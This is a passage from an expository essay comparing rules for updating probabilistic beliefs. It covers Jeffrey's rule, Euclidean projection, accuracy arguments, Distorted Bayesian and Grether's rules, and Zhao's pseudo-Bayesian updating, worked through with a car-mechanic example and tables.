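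The difference becomes more serious when the evidence lowers the probability of E. Suppose the blurred reading looks like "flat", and the mechanic gives {s2, s3} a probability of 0.2. Projection would have to take 0.10 from each of the two faults, but the pump's probability is only 0.05. The perpendicular therefore lands outside the triangle, and the nearest permitted belief is (0.80, 0.20, 0). She now gives the pump zero probability, although the reading concerned only the battery and left a 20% chance that something else was wrong. Any reading that puts {s2, s3} at 0.30 or below has this effect. Jeffrey's rule gives (0.80, 0.175, 0.025).

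### The argument from accuracy

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) give a philosophical defence of projection in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, where they derive updating rules from the norm that an agent ought to approximate the truth. They regard accuracy as more fundamental than the usual reasons for being a Bayesian. They argue that, as far as purely epistemic considerations go, someone who could expect to be more accurate by exposing herself to a Dutch book should do so. Since the argument concerns only closeness to the truth, it makes no reference to the agent's options or plans.

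They measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between a belief and the truth, where the truth gives 1 to the actual state and 0 to the others. This is essentially the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts. If the battery is flat, the mechanic's prior has an inaccuracy of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.285. Their companion paper, *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, argues that only quadratic measures like this one keep an agent out of certain epistemic dilemmas. After new evidence, the agent should choose the belief that has the lowest expected inaccuracy among those that fit the evidence, using her prior probabilities to calculate the expectation over the states that are still possible.

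When evidence is certain, the states it rules out drop out of the calculation. If the battery passes a reliable test, the mechanic must choose a probability x for the pump and 1 − x for the starter. Her inaccuracy will be 2x² if the starter has failed and 2(1 − x)² if the pump is broken. She weights these by her prior probabilities, 0.35 and 0.05, and the total is lowest when 0.35x = 0.05(1 − x), so x = 0.125. Leitgeb and Pettigrew prove that, for certain evidence, this method always gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

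Uncertain evidence constrains the mechanic's probabilities without ruling out any state, so her expected inaccuracy covers all three states. It equals the squared distance between the new belief and the prior, plus a constant. Minimising it is therefore Euclidean projection, including the cut-off at zero. With the cracked screen and a probability of 0.8 for {s2, s3}, the expected inaccuracy under her prior is 0.755 for projection and 0.80 for Jeffrey's rule.

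The order of the evidence can then affect the result, because each new statement may override the last. In one of their examples, a person in the distance is Paul (a blond man), Jeff (a black-haired man) or Taj (a black-haired woman), with priors of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the observer first gives "male" a probability of 1/2 and then "black hair" a probability of 3/4, Taj ends at 11/24 and Paul at 1/4. In the reverse order, Taj ends at 1/2 and Paul at 5/48. Jeffrey's rule also depends on the order, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew borrow the philosopher Marc Lange's defence of it. Lange holds that an experience that moves "male" to 1/2 from one starting belief differs from one that moves it there from another, so swapping the statements doesn't swap the experiences.

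### The jump at certainty

The two halves of the accuracy argument give different results for near-certain and certain evidence. As the mechanic's confidence that the battery is good approaches 1, projection moves her probabilities toward 0.65 for the starter and 0.35 for the pump. At certainty, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's account switches to Bayes' rule, and her probabilities jump to 0.875 and 0.125.

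| Probability that the battery is good | Jeffrey's rule: battery, starter, pump | Leitgeb and Pettigrew: battery, starter, pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80, 0.175, 0.025 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.55, 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01, 0.866, 0.124 | 0.01, 0.645, 0.345 |
| Certain | 0, 0.875, 0.125 | 0, 0.875, 0.125 |

The gap comes from the flat-battery state. Even when the mechanic is 99% sure that the battery is good, her expected inaccuracy is still calculated with the flat battery's old weight of 0.60. If the battery is flat, any probability she gives to the starter and the pump adds to her inaccuracy, and under a squared measure a fixed total adds least when it is split evenly between them. This moves her odds from seven to one toward equal. Once she is certain that the battery is good, the flat-battery state drops out of the sum and the effect disappears.

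Leitgeb and Pettigrew think this is right. They say that ruling out a state and giving it a very low probability are responses to different evidence, so neither has to be the limit of the other. They also count it as an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a probability from zero.

Their distinction is coherent, but it has implausible results for the mechanic. If she is 99.9% sure that the battery is good, she should put about 0.35 on the pump, but if she is completely sure, she should put 0.125 on it. It is hard to see why removing the last 0.1% of doubt about the battery should change her credence in the pump so much. Credences of zero cause trouble too. Suppose the mechanic who reached (0.80, 0.20, 0) after the blurred reading retests the battery with a better instrument and finds that it is certainly good. Bayes' rule, which Leitgeb and Pettigrew prescribe here, makes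 her certain that the starter has failed. She has then ruled out the pump completely, although her only evidence is two tests of the battery.

### Ghosts and the red car

In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* (2012), the philosopher Ben Levinstein argued that projection is an irrational way to update. He regards the zeros and the jump as problems, but not necessarily fatal ones. His main objection is that projection turns unrelated matters into evidence about each other.

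In his example, a car stands behind a door. You are about 95% sure that it is blue and give the remaining 5% to red. Whatever the car's colour, you give the existence of ghosts a probability of about 0.0005. The door opens in fairly good light, and your probability for red rises to 0.99. Jeffrey's rule leaves your probability for ghosts unchanged. Projection splits the added 0.94 equally between the red-car state with ghosts and the one without, so your probability for ghosts rises to about 0.47. If you had instead become certain that the car was red, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's account would have left it at about 0.0005.

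Projection can also raise your confidence in a claim when the evidence counts against it. In another of Levinstein's cases, you give a president a 43% chance of re-election, but only 25% if unemployment rises. You then go from 20% to 98% confident that unemployment will rise. Projection raises your confidence in re-election to 44%, whereas Jeffrey's rule lowers it to about 25%.

Some people use the Brier score only to judge beliefs at a single time and would never update by projection. Levinstein's argument against them concerns Alice, who has the prior in the car example and updates by Jeffrey's rule. A scientist forces her to take one of two pills. One gives her the belief she would reach by projection after the glimpse of the car, and the other gives her the belief she would reach by Jeffrey's rule. Neither comes with any evidence. If she chooses by expected Brier score, she takes the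 projection pill. Yet if she saw the car and became 99% sure it was red, she would adopt the belief from the other pill. The argument, which Levinstein admits is rough, shows that her measure of accuracy and her updating rule lead her to different beliefs, but not that she is certain to do worse.

### Repairing the accuracy argument

Leitgeb and Pettigrew had already considered adding rigidity to the constraints to solve this problem. If the mechanic takes her evidence to require that the odds between the starter and the pump stay the same, only one belief satisfies the constraints, the one Jeffrey's rule gives. They hold that neither rule is logically correct, because the agent's evidence determines the constraints and the theory doesn't specify which constraints she should accept. Levinstein calls adding rigidity ad hoc. He argues that if accuracy is the ultimate aim, an agent has no reason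 to sacrifice some of it to preserve her old conditional probabilities, and that preserving them should instead follow from the right measure of accuracy.

He solves this by measuring inaccuracy with the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual state. The score's expected value under the prior differs from prior-first KL divergence only by a constant, so minimising it gives Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. For certain evidence, dropping the excluded states from the sum removes the infinite term, and the result is Bayes' rule. There is now no jump between the two cases, since the starter's probability rises smoothly through 0.866 to 0.875 as the evidence approaches certainty.

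Eva and colleagues accept Levinstein's objection and add a reason for choosing this score in particular. Accuracy theorists usually require a strictly proper score, under which every agent expects her own belief to be the most accurate. Each such score defines a distance between beliefs, and prior-first KL is the only one of these distances that is also an f-divergence, so anyone who wants to minimise both expected inaccuracy and an f-divergence must use it. This matters because different f-divergences lead to different updated beliefs once the evidence is more complicated than the probability of an event.

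The argument assumes Jeffrey's rule, so it will not persuade anyone who, like Leitgeb and Pettigrew, thinks rigidity is sometimes inappropriate. It also doesn't answer their case for quadratic measures. The dispute therefore depends on whether the ghost example counts more heavily against the Brier score than the epistemic dilemmas count against its rivals. It does, because the example requires only an ordinary glimpse of a car and two unrelated questions.

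Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, doubts that the existing accounts derive learning from accuracy, because they presuppose norms about evidence that the pursuit of accuracy cannot justify. The mechanic's case suggests why. Under any strictly proper score, she expects her prior to be more accurate than any alternative, so accuracy alone gives her no reason to change it when the tester reads "good". The constraint that makes her change it comes from outside the theory. Gallow proposes instead that a learning experience changes how the agent values accuracy, which in turn changes her beliefs. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's treatment of certain evidence already resembles this, since the mechanic who has ruled out a flat battery stops counting how accurate she would be if it were flat.

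## Inertial updating with a subjective distance

Leitgeb, Pettigrew and Levinstein disagree about which distance between beliefs a rational agent should use. Dominiak and colleagues want to describe how people actually revise their beliefs, so they let each agent have her own. In inertial updating, an agent with prior μ who learns the event E adopts

ρ(μ, E) = the belief π that minimises d(π) among those with π(E) = 1

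where d(π) is her personal measure of how far π lies from the prior. The only requirement is that d be smaller at the prior than at any other belief. Otherwise she should already have moved to some other belief before hearing any news.

If she was already certain of E, the prior is one of the permitted beliefs, so she keeps it. She can also update after a null event, because d assigns a distance to every belief. In an example from Dominiak and colleagues, the agent gives heads and tails 1/2 each, then learns that a coin landed on neither face. Her distance can rank the remaining beliefs in tiers. The nearest belief might put 7/8 on one edge and 1/8 on the other, thinner edge, and she would consider stranger outcomes only if she learned that the coin landed on neither edge. Myerson's conditional probability systems all have this form, with Bayes' rule applied within each tier.

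In a looser version, the agent moves only part of the way to the nearest belief. If the mechanic puts a weight of 0.2 on her prior and 0.8 on the Bayesian posterior, she ends at (0.12, 0.77, 0.11) and still assigns a 12% probability to a flat battery after the battery has passed its test. This violates consequentialism, but it may suit someone who doubts the test or her memory of it.

### Bayes' rule with transformed probabilities

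Minimising an f-divergence leads to Bayes' rule because every state in E ends with the same ratio of new to old probability. Dominiak and colleagues replace each prior probability in the formula with a transformed one, δ(μ(s)), where δ is a fixed function. By the same reasoning, the new probabilities are then proportional to the transformed ones:

ρ(s) = δ(μ(s)) / Σ δ(μ(t)), summing over the states t in E

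They call this family Distorted Bayesian. Its simplest members raise each probability to a power. When the battery passes its test, the odds of starter against pump become 7 raised to that power. A power of 0.8 gives odds of 4.7 to one, or a probability of 0.826 for the starter, and a power of 1.2 gives 10.3 to one, or 0.912. Powers below 1 move the odds toward even, and powers above 1 move them further from even.

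An S-shaped function can do both. With δ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(6(0.5 − x))), the three faults have weights of 0.646, 0.289 and 0.063. The battery's weight is 2.2 times the starter's, up from 1.7 times under the prior, but the starter's is only 4.6 times the pump's, down from 7 times. Confirmation bias needs a function with a jump, which adds a bonus to any state with a prior above 1/2. If the bonus is 0.2, the mechanic overrates the battery whenever the news leaves it possible. When the news rules it out, she follows Bayes' rule.

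| Rule | Starter, after {s2, s3} | Battery, after {s1, s2} | Battery, after {s1, s3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.875 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Power 0.8 | 0.826 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Power 1.2 | 0.912 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| S-shaped | 0.821 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Confirmation bias, bonus 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Two axioms characterize this family among inertial updaters. Consistency requires that if two states were equally likely before the news, they stay equally likely after any news that leaves both possible, so a state's weight depends on its prior probability and not on which state it is. Independence of irrelevant information requires that the odds between two states be the same after every event that contains both, so the weights are the same for every event.

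The longer list of faults illustrates the second axiom. The priors are 0.60 for the battery, 0.30 for the starter, 0.05 for the pump and 0.05 for the fuse. With a power of 0.8, the starter is 4.2 times as likely as the pump whether the mechanic has ruled out the battery alone or both the battery and the fuse. Euclidean projection satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second. It makes the starter twice as likely as the pump when only the battery is ruled out, but 1.67 times as likely when the fuse is ruled out too. With three faults, the second axiom holds trivially, because any two faults appear together in only one event smaller than the full list, so the characterisation needs at least four states.

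The second axiom applies only to beliefs formed after news. If it also applied to the prior, the odds after every event would have to equal the prior odds, and only Bayes' rule would satisfy it. An agent who also keeps the prior's ranking of the states has an increasing δ. In their 2022 draft, Dominiak and colleagues showed that keeping the ranking is a weak condition by itself, because the agent can then use a different transformation for each event.

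### Which belief the distance starts from

The Distorted Bayesian formula doesn't quite meet the one requirement on distances, that they be smallest at the prior. With a power of 0.8 it is smallest at (0.56, 0.36, 0.08), so taken literally it would move the mechanic there from her prior before she had heard anything. If she then applied Bayes' rule to the test result, she would give the starter 0.826, exactly the distorted answer, so the formula describes a Bayesian with a different prior.

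If the prior gives every state some probability, we can easily repair the formula by keeping it everywhere except at the prior, where we set its value below all the others. No posterior changes, because the prior isn't a permitted belief after any event that rules out a state. The repaired agent is non-Bayesian because she bets according to her prior until news arrives and according to a distorted version of it afterwards.

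Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, study agents who distort their beliefs all the time. They call a distortion coherent if the agent reaches the same belief whether she distorts first and then applies Bayes' rule to the event, or the other way round. The S-shaped function fails this test. Distorting first gives the starter 0.82, but applying Bayes' rule first and distorting the resulting 0.875 and 0.125 gives it 0.90. A power of 0.8 gives 0.826 either way. With three or more states, they prove that a continuous distortion that neither creates nor removes zeros is coherent exactly when

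distorted probability of s is proportional to ψ(s) × p(s)^α

where p is the undistorted belief, α is a positive power and ψ(s) is a positive weight attached to the state.

Agents of this kind are dynamically consistent if they bet according to their distorted beliefs both before and after the news. The mechanic with a power of 0.8 therefore keeps to her plans if she acts on (0.56, 0.36, 0.08) before the test, but breaks them if she acts on her original prior until the result comes in.

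Distorting beliefs after each test can also make the final belief depend on whether she learns the results together or separately. Suppose she starts with the longer list of faults and rules out the battery on Monday and the fuse on Tuesday. If she treats Monday's belief as a new prior and distorts it again, the starter's odds against the pump fall from 6 to 4.2 and then to 3.1. If she learned both results at once, they would fall only to 4.2. Dominiak and colleagues avoid this by measuring every posterior's distance from the original prior, so their agent has to remember what she believed before either test.

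### Grether's rule and evidence from signals

Economists more often study noisy signals than events that rule states out. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested the claim of psychologists that people ignore prior probabilities, and he stated their prediction within a more general model. It held for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive. In what is now called Grether's rule, each state's posterior probability is proportional to

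μ(s)^α × L(s)^β

where L(s) is the likelihood of the signal in state s. Bayes' rule has α = β = 1. Taking logarithms makes the log of the posterior odds equal to α times the log of the prior odds plus β times the log of the likelihood ratio, so an experimenter can estimate both exponents by regression.

In the mechanic's case, the clicking noise had likelihoods of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Dominiak and colleagues illustrate the rule with three pairs of exponents, which give her the following beliefs.

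| Exponent on prior (α) | Exponent on likelihood (β) | Battery | Starter | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

An agent who neglects the prior and overreacts to the noise decides that the starter is the more likely fault. When news only rules states out, each likelihood is 1 or 0, so β makes no difference and Grether's rule becomes the power distortion with exponent α.

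Inertial updating can produce the whole family of Grether's rules. If each state describes both the fault and the noise, the prior for "failed starter and click" is 0.35 × 0.8. Raising that product to a power gives Grether's rule with equal exponents. For unequal exponents, Dominiak and colleagues build a distance that transforms the prior and the likelihood separately. Chambers and colleagues find that only equal exponents are coherent. With an exponent of 0.8 on the prior and 1.4 on the likelihood, the agent puts 0.55 on the starter. If she applied Bayes' rule first and then distorted the result as she distorts her priors, she would put 0.48 on it.

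The exponent on the prior also affects how long evidence influences beliefs. If each posterior serves as the prior for the next signal, an agent with α = 0.8 raises the effect of every earlier signal to the power 0.8 each time she hears a new one. Each signal therefore has less effect as new ones arrive, so the order of the signals matters.

### One minimisation for Bayes' rule and its distortions

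Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, derives Grether's rule by treating updating as a compromise between the prior and the evidence. The agent chooses the belief q that minimises

D(q, μ) − λ × Σ q(s) log L(s) + κ × H(q)

Here D is the KL divergence from the prior, with the posterior as the first argument, and the sum measures how well q fits the signal. H(q) is the entropy, −Σ q(s) log q(s), which is larger when a belief is more spread out.

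Minimising the first term alone leaves the agent at her prior, while minimising the second alone would make the mechanic certain of the starter, because that fault makes a click most likely. With λ = 1 and κ = 0, the Bayesian posterior minimises the sum. Its total is 0.536, compared with 0.609 for staying at the prior after the click and 1.273 for certainty about the starter. When the news is an event, the states outside it have zero likelihood. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the second term forces the agent to give those states zero probability, which is the constraint in inertial updating.

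The parameter λ sets the weight on the evidence and gives Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = λ. Strzalecki interprets λ below 1 as imperfect confidence in the agent's model of how signals arise. Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers recommend setting λ below 1 to guard against a wrong model, so behaviour that economists classify as an error can also be deliberate caution.

The last term adds an attitude to uncertainty. For κ below 1, the solution is Grether's rule with

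α = 1/(1 − κ) and β = λ/(1 − κ)

If κ is negative, the agent dislikes beliefs close to certainty. If κ is positive, she prefers simple, concentrated beliefs, and once κ reaches 1 she puts probability 1 on the state with the largest value of μ(s) × L(s)^λ. In the clicking car example with λ = 1, that state is the battery, with a value of 0.300 against 0.280 for the starter.

Any pair of positive exponents corresponds to one pair (λ, κ). The agent with exponents 0.8 and 1.4 has λ = 1.75 and κ = −0.25, so she gives the evidence too much weight and dislikes certainty. The agent with 0.8 for both has the same dislike of certainty, but λ = 1, so she trusts the evidence exactly as a Bayesian does. This is more informative than "underweights both", but it replaces two numbers with two others, so data on updating alone can't show that it is right. To test it, an experimenter would have to change something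 that should affect only λ or only κ, such as how well the subjects understand the source of the signals.

### Wishful thinking

A Distorted Bayesian agent treats two equally likely states alike, so she can't favour a state because she would like it to be true. To model an agent who can, Dominiak and colleagues use a distance they call Mixed Bayesian. It yields the rule that the car's owner used when he added a weight of 1 to the pump and, after the battery test, reached probabilities of 0.75 for the pump and 0.25 for the starter.

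The updated belief is a weighted average of two Bayesian updates, one of the prior and one of the added weights. The prior's share is μ(E)/(μ(E) + w(E)), where w(E) is the total weight added within E. For the owner, this is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The less he expected the event, the more his hopes influence his updated belief, and after a null event they determine it entirely. In this example, he now considers the fault he had thought least likely to be the most likely, a conclusion that no Distorted Bayesian with an increasing δ could reach.

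Chambers and colleagues show how such a preference could arise. Their agent enjoys expecting good outcomes, so she chooses the belief that maximises her expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from the truth. If the penalty is 1/K times the posterior-first KL divergence, she multiplies the probability of each state s by e^(K × u(s)), where u(s) is her utility in that state. Suppose the owner has utility 1 if the pump is at fault and 0 otherwise. If K is about 3.04, he multiplies the pump's probability by 21, from 0.05 to 1.05, and again ends at 0.75. The two formulas give different results if he had already ruled out the pump, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero, while adding a weight does not.

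The two rules also respond differently when the stakes change. If the warranty becomes twice as valuable to him, the multiplier rises from 21 to 441 and he puts probability 0.98 on the pump after the same test. This rule therefore depends on the decision problem. The Mixed Bayesian rule depends on it only if its weights come from what the agent stands to gain, rather than from a fixed trait such as a mechanic's lasting suspicion of fuel pumps.

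The axioms of inertial updating require a single posterior to account for how the agent ranks all acts after each event. The owner therefore can't be more confident about the pump when he considers a bet on the pump than when he considers a bet on the starter. But a warranty he already holds stays the same whichever bets an observer offers him, so the axioms can't rule out that it influences his beliefs.

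It also seems unlikely that the owner would start thinking wishfully only after a battery test. If he already held the beliefs (0.30, 0.175, 0.525) before the test, he is a Bayesian with an optimistic prior, and Bayes' rule is enough to explain his 0.75.

### What the distance explains

Saying that the mechanic moved to the nearest permitted belief explains little if any distance is allowed. If she always leaves some probability on every state that the news leaves possible, there is a distance that makes every posterior she reports the nearest permitted belief. Dominiak and colleagues acknowledge that, without dynamic consistency, their model does not restrict the odds between the starter and the pump after the battery test.

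The general model does restrict agents who rule out states that the news left open. The mechanic can't become certain of the battery after {s1, s2} and of the starter after {s2, s3} if she also becomes certain of the pump after {s1, s3}. Certainty about the battery would have to be nearer to her prior than certainty about the starter, the starter nearer than the pump, and the pump nearer than the battery. Dynamic coherence, the axiom that forbids such circular reactions, also makes the model equivalent in behaviour to Ortoleva's hypothesis testing.

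Fixed weights, as in the Distorted and Mixed Bayesian formulas, imply much more. The odds of battery against pump after {s1, s3} must equal the odds of battery against starter after {s1, s2}, multiplied by the odds of starter against pump after {s2, s3}. If δ is also a power function, one posterior determines the rest. Suppose the mechanic goes to 2/3 and 1/3 after the battery test, the reaction that Dominiak and colleagues find plausible. Then 7^α = 2, so α is 0.36, and she should put 0.55 on the battery after {s1, s2} and 0.71 after {s1, s3}, which an experimenter could check. These predictions come from the fixed weights, and they would also hold for an agent who applied Bayes' rule to transformed probabilities with no notion of distance.

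An agent who passes such a test could still be a Bayesian. The mechanic who puts 0.826 on the starter may think she is 1.48 times as likely to hear "the battery is fine" if the pump is broken as if the starter has failed, perhaps because she knows that her assistant skips the test when he suspects the starter. *Inertial Updating with General Information* proves that Bayes' rule hardly restricts responses to an unknown source, and the proof covers any rule that never lowers the probability of a state inside the reported event and always lowers that of a state outside it. The power of 0.8 meets this condition for every test result she could get. To exclude the Bayesian account, an experimenter has to control how the news reaches her and make sure that she understands it.

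## Pseudo-Bayesian updating on comparisons of likelihood

Suppose a colleague tells the mechanic that the starter motor is at least as likely to be at fault as the battery. She trusts him but doesn't know what led him to say so, so Bayes' rule gives her no definite answer. *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) proposes a way to update on statements of this form. The agent has a prior over the states, but no beliefs about which statements she might hear or why.

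In Zhao's main example, Alice lives in a city with a virus outbreak. She believes the local government, which claims the virus is less contagious than SARS. Then she sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions at least as strict as those of the SARS years. She had never thought about what he would do in either case, but she infers from his behaviour that she is at least as likely to catch the new virus, if exposed, as to catch SARS. Zhao's rule uses only this comparison and her prior, so her new belief is the same whether she is deciding about masks or a holiday.

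Zhao therefore leaves it to the agent to draw the comparison and asks what she should believe once she has accepted it. Drawing the comparison is a difficult part of the inference. Another observer might decide that the doctor is a nervous man or lives with a frail parent, and draw no comparison at all.

### Three axioms

Zhao defines an updating rule as a function that takes a prior and a statement "A is at least as likely as B" and gives a posterior under which the statement is true. An agent who hears several statements applies the rule to each in turn, remembering only her current probabilities. Zhao requires the rule to satisfy three axioms.

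Stationarity requires a person to keep her beliefs when she hears something she already believes. If the mechanic gives the battery a probability of 0.60 and the starter 0.35, she keeps those probabilities when she hears that the battery is at least as likely as the starter.

Reduction deals with overlapping events. Some people would catch both viruses if exposed to both, and they count equally on each side of Alice's comparison. Reduction requires her to cancel these cases and treat the statement as a comparison between catching only the new virus and catching only SARS.

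Exchangeability requires that the order of two statements make no difference if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Zhao calls such statements orthogonal. Once the agent has cancelled any overlap, a statement sorts the states into those in A, those in B and the rest. Two statements are orthogonal if all the states that one of them compares lie within a single group of the other. (A statement whose event A has prior probability zero counts as comparing all the states, for a reason that will become clear below.)

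For a fair die, for example, the statement "1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5}" divides the faces into {1}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 6}. It is orthogonal to "3 is at least as likely as {4, 5}", which compares only faces within {3, 4, 5}. It is not orthogonal to "2 is at least as likely as 1", because raising the probability of 1 makes the latter harder to satisfy.

### What the agent does with a comparison

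Let L and R be the two events with any overlap removed, where L should be at least as likely as R. Zhao proves that a rule satisfies the axioms exactly when it works as follows.

- If L is already at least as likely as R, the agent changes nothing.
- If L is less likely than R but has some probability, she moves probability from R to L until L is at least as likely. The ratios between states within L stay the same, as do those within R, and every other state keeps its probability.
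- If L has probability zero, she cannot raise it, so she lowers R to zero and scales up everything else in proportion.

A further condition limits how the amount she moves can vary from one prior to another.

Suppose Alice gives 0.24 to catching only SARS, 0.08 to catching only the new virus and 0.06 to catching both. If she moves just enough probability to make catching either virus equally likely, the first two probabilities become 0.16 each, so her total for each virus is 0.22. If she thought that the new virus kills 2% of those who catch it, whether or not they are also vulnerable to SARS, she still thinks so, because she has learned only about how easily it spreads.

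Bayes' rule comes from the case in which L has probability zero. Learning that an event E has occurred amounts to learning that the empty event is at least as likely as not-E. The empty event has probability zero, so the probability of not-E must fall to zero, and the probabilities of the states in E scale up in proportion. Zhao calls the rules pseudo-Bayesian because they agree with Bayes' rule whenever the prior over states is enough to apply it, and they extend it to comparisons.

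The fixed ratios follow from Stationarity and Exchangeability. Before any news, the owner of the fair die believes that 4 is at least as likely as 3. Suppose she hears this statement and then hears that 1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5}. By Stationarity the first statement doesn't change her belief, so her final belief is the same as if she had heard only the second. If she hears them in the other order, her final belief must make 4 at least as likely as 3. The statements are orthogonal, so by Exchangeability the two final beliefs must be the same, and 4 must still be at least as likely as 3 after the news about 1. The same argument with 3 and 4 swapped shows that they remain equally likely.

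Zhao gets from equal probabilities to arbitrary ratios by cutting events into many equally likely pieces. This works only if the agent can always divide an event further, which is impossible if the six faces of a die are the only states. He therefore treats each face as a group of finer states, which might also specify where the die comes to rest. If there are only finitely many states, the axioms don't single out these rules.

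The rule never raises a probability of zero, and this has a strange consequence. Suppose the mechanic's prior is 0.60 for the battery, 0.399 for the starter and 0.001 for the pump, and her colleague says that the pump is at least as likely as the battery. If she moves just enough probability, the battery and the pump end at about 0.30 each. But if her prior had been zero for the pump and 0.40 for the starter, the same statement would reduce the battery to zero and make her certain that the starter had failed, although her colleague had not mentioned the starter. If L has probability zero and R has probability one, no posterior is available and she ignores the statement. Zhao notes that a weaker version of Exchangeability would let an agent raise a zero, but he would then need another axiom to determine how the agent spreads the new probability.

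### How far to move

The axioms leave one number open for each statement. If the owner of the fair die hears that 1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5}, she must keep probability 1/6 on each of 2 and 6. The other four faces share the remaining 2/3, with 3, 4 and 5 equally likely, so her posterior depends only on the probability p she gives to 1. Each of 3, 4 and 5 gets (2/3 − p)/3, and p can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

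Under the conservative rule she moves just enough probability from R to L to make them equally likely, which gives (1/3, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/6). Under the radical rule she moves all of R's probability to L, which gives (2/3, 1/6, 0, 0, 0, 1/6), so no later statement can make her give up the comparison. The neutral rule makes L twice as likely as R.

| Rule | Face 1 | Faces 2 and 6, each | Faces 3, 4 and 5, each | Prior-first KL distance from the fair die |
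|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Conservative | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 0.087 |
| Neutral | 4/9 | 1/6 | 2/27 | 0.242 |
| Radical | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | infinite |

Zhao justifies the neutral rule on the grounds that, if every distribution in which L is at least as likely as R is equally plausible, L is on average twice as likely as R. This holds if the agent regards every ratio of R's probability to L's between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, since the average ratio is then 1/2. But if she regards every share of L in their combined probability between 1/2 and 1 as equally plausible, the average share is 3/4, which makes L three times as likely as R. The neutral rule therefore depends on an arbitrary choice to average ratios rather than shares.

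The conservative rule has a better argument. Zhao adds a fourth axiom, Conservatism, which requires the agent to judge the two events equally likely whenever a statement contradicts her prior. She believed that R was at least as likely as L, and is now told that L is at least as likely as R. Both can be true only if the events are equally likely. An agent who gives up no more of her old beliefs than she has to will therefore judge them equally likely, much as belief revision theorists recommend for beliefs without probabilities.

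### Why equality minimises KL divergence

With Conservatism, Zhao's rule is the same as moving to the nearest belief that satisfies the statement, where the measure of distance is prior-first KL divergence. Let l, r and c be the prior probabilities of L, R and the remaining states, with l smaller than r, and let x, y and z be the new ones. As with events, the distance is smallest when the ratios within each group stay the same, so the agent only has to minimise

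l × ln(l/x) + r × ln(r/y) + c × ln(c/z)

subject to x being at least y. The distance is convex and smallest at the prior, which violates the constraint, so the nearest permitted belief lies on the boundary, where x = y and z = 1 − 2x. Leaving out the constant terms, she must maximise

(l + r) × ln x + c × ln(1 − 2x)

The slope is zero when (l + r)/x = 2c/(1 − 2x). Since l + r + c = 1, this gives x = (l + r)/2 and z = c. The two events split their combined probability equally, and the remaining probability is unchanged. For the die, x = (1/6 + 1/2)/2 = 1/3. If l is zero, every permitted belief is infinitely far from the prior, and the agent must drop the excluded states from the sum, as she did for events.

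The direction of the divergence matters here, although it made no difference for plain events. Posterior-first KL would raise the probabilities of 2 and 6 from 0.167 to 0.183 each, and Euclidean projection would raise them to 0.20, even though the statement didn't concern those faces. *Inertial Updating with General Information* proves that, among the α-divergences, a family of f-divergences, only prior-first KL leaves the probabilities of unmentioned states unchanged for every comparison of likelihood.

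Zhao interprets this direction using a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that 1 is at least as likely as {3, 4, 5}, and she watches endless rolls of a die that is in fact fair. She can't abandon her assumption even though the data contradict it, so she ends up believing in the permitted die that fits the rolls best, which has probabilities (1/3, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/6). The conservative agent likewise behaves as if her prior were the true distribution and the statement restricted which distributions she could believe.

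Conservatism is less convincing as a response to an expert. Alice's neighbour may be taking even stricter precautions than he did against SARS, which suggests that he thinks the new virus is more contagious, perhaps much more. A conservative Alice would still be indifferent between betting on catching one and betting on catching the other. She could conclude more if she could infer a definite ratio from his behaviour, because Zhao's approach extends easily to statements such as "A is twice as likely as B". The mechanic who hears that the starter is twice as likely as the battery updates to (0.317, 0.633, 0.05).

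Zhao also allows for doubt about the source by letting each state record whether the source is reliable and reading the statement as "if the source is reliable, A is at least as likely as B". Suppose the mechanic thinks there is an even chance that her colleague is reliable, whatever the fault is. The conservative rule then equalises the probabilities of the battery and the starter only in the states where he is reliable. She ends with 0.54 for the battery, 0.41 for the starter and 0.05 for the pump, so she still thinks the battery is more likely. But her probability that he is reliable stays at 0.5 however surprising his statement is, because the rule only moves probability between the two events it compares.

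### Recency bias and repetition

An agent who stores only her current probabilities can lose what she learned from an earlier statement. In one of Zhao's examples, three states have priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The agent uses the conservative rule and hears alternately that state 2 is at least as likely as state 3 and that state 1 is at least as likely as state 2. Both statements can be true at once, but the first raises the probability of state 2 and the second lowers it.

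| Latest statement | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 is at least as likely as 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 is at least as likely as 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 is at least as likely as 3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 is at least as likely as 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |

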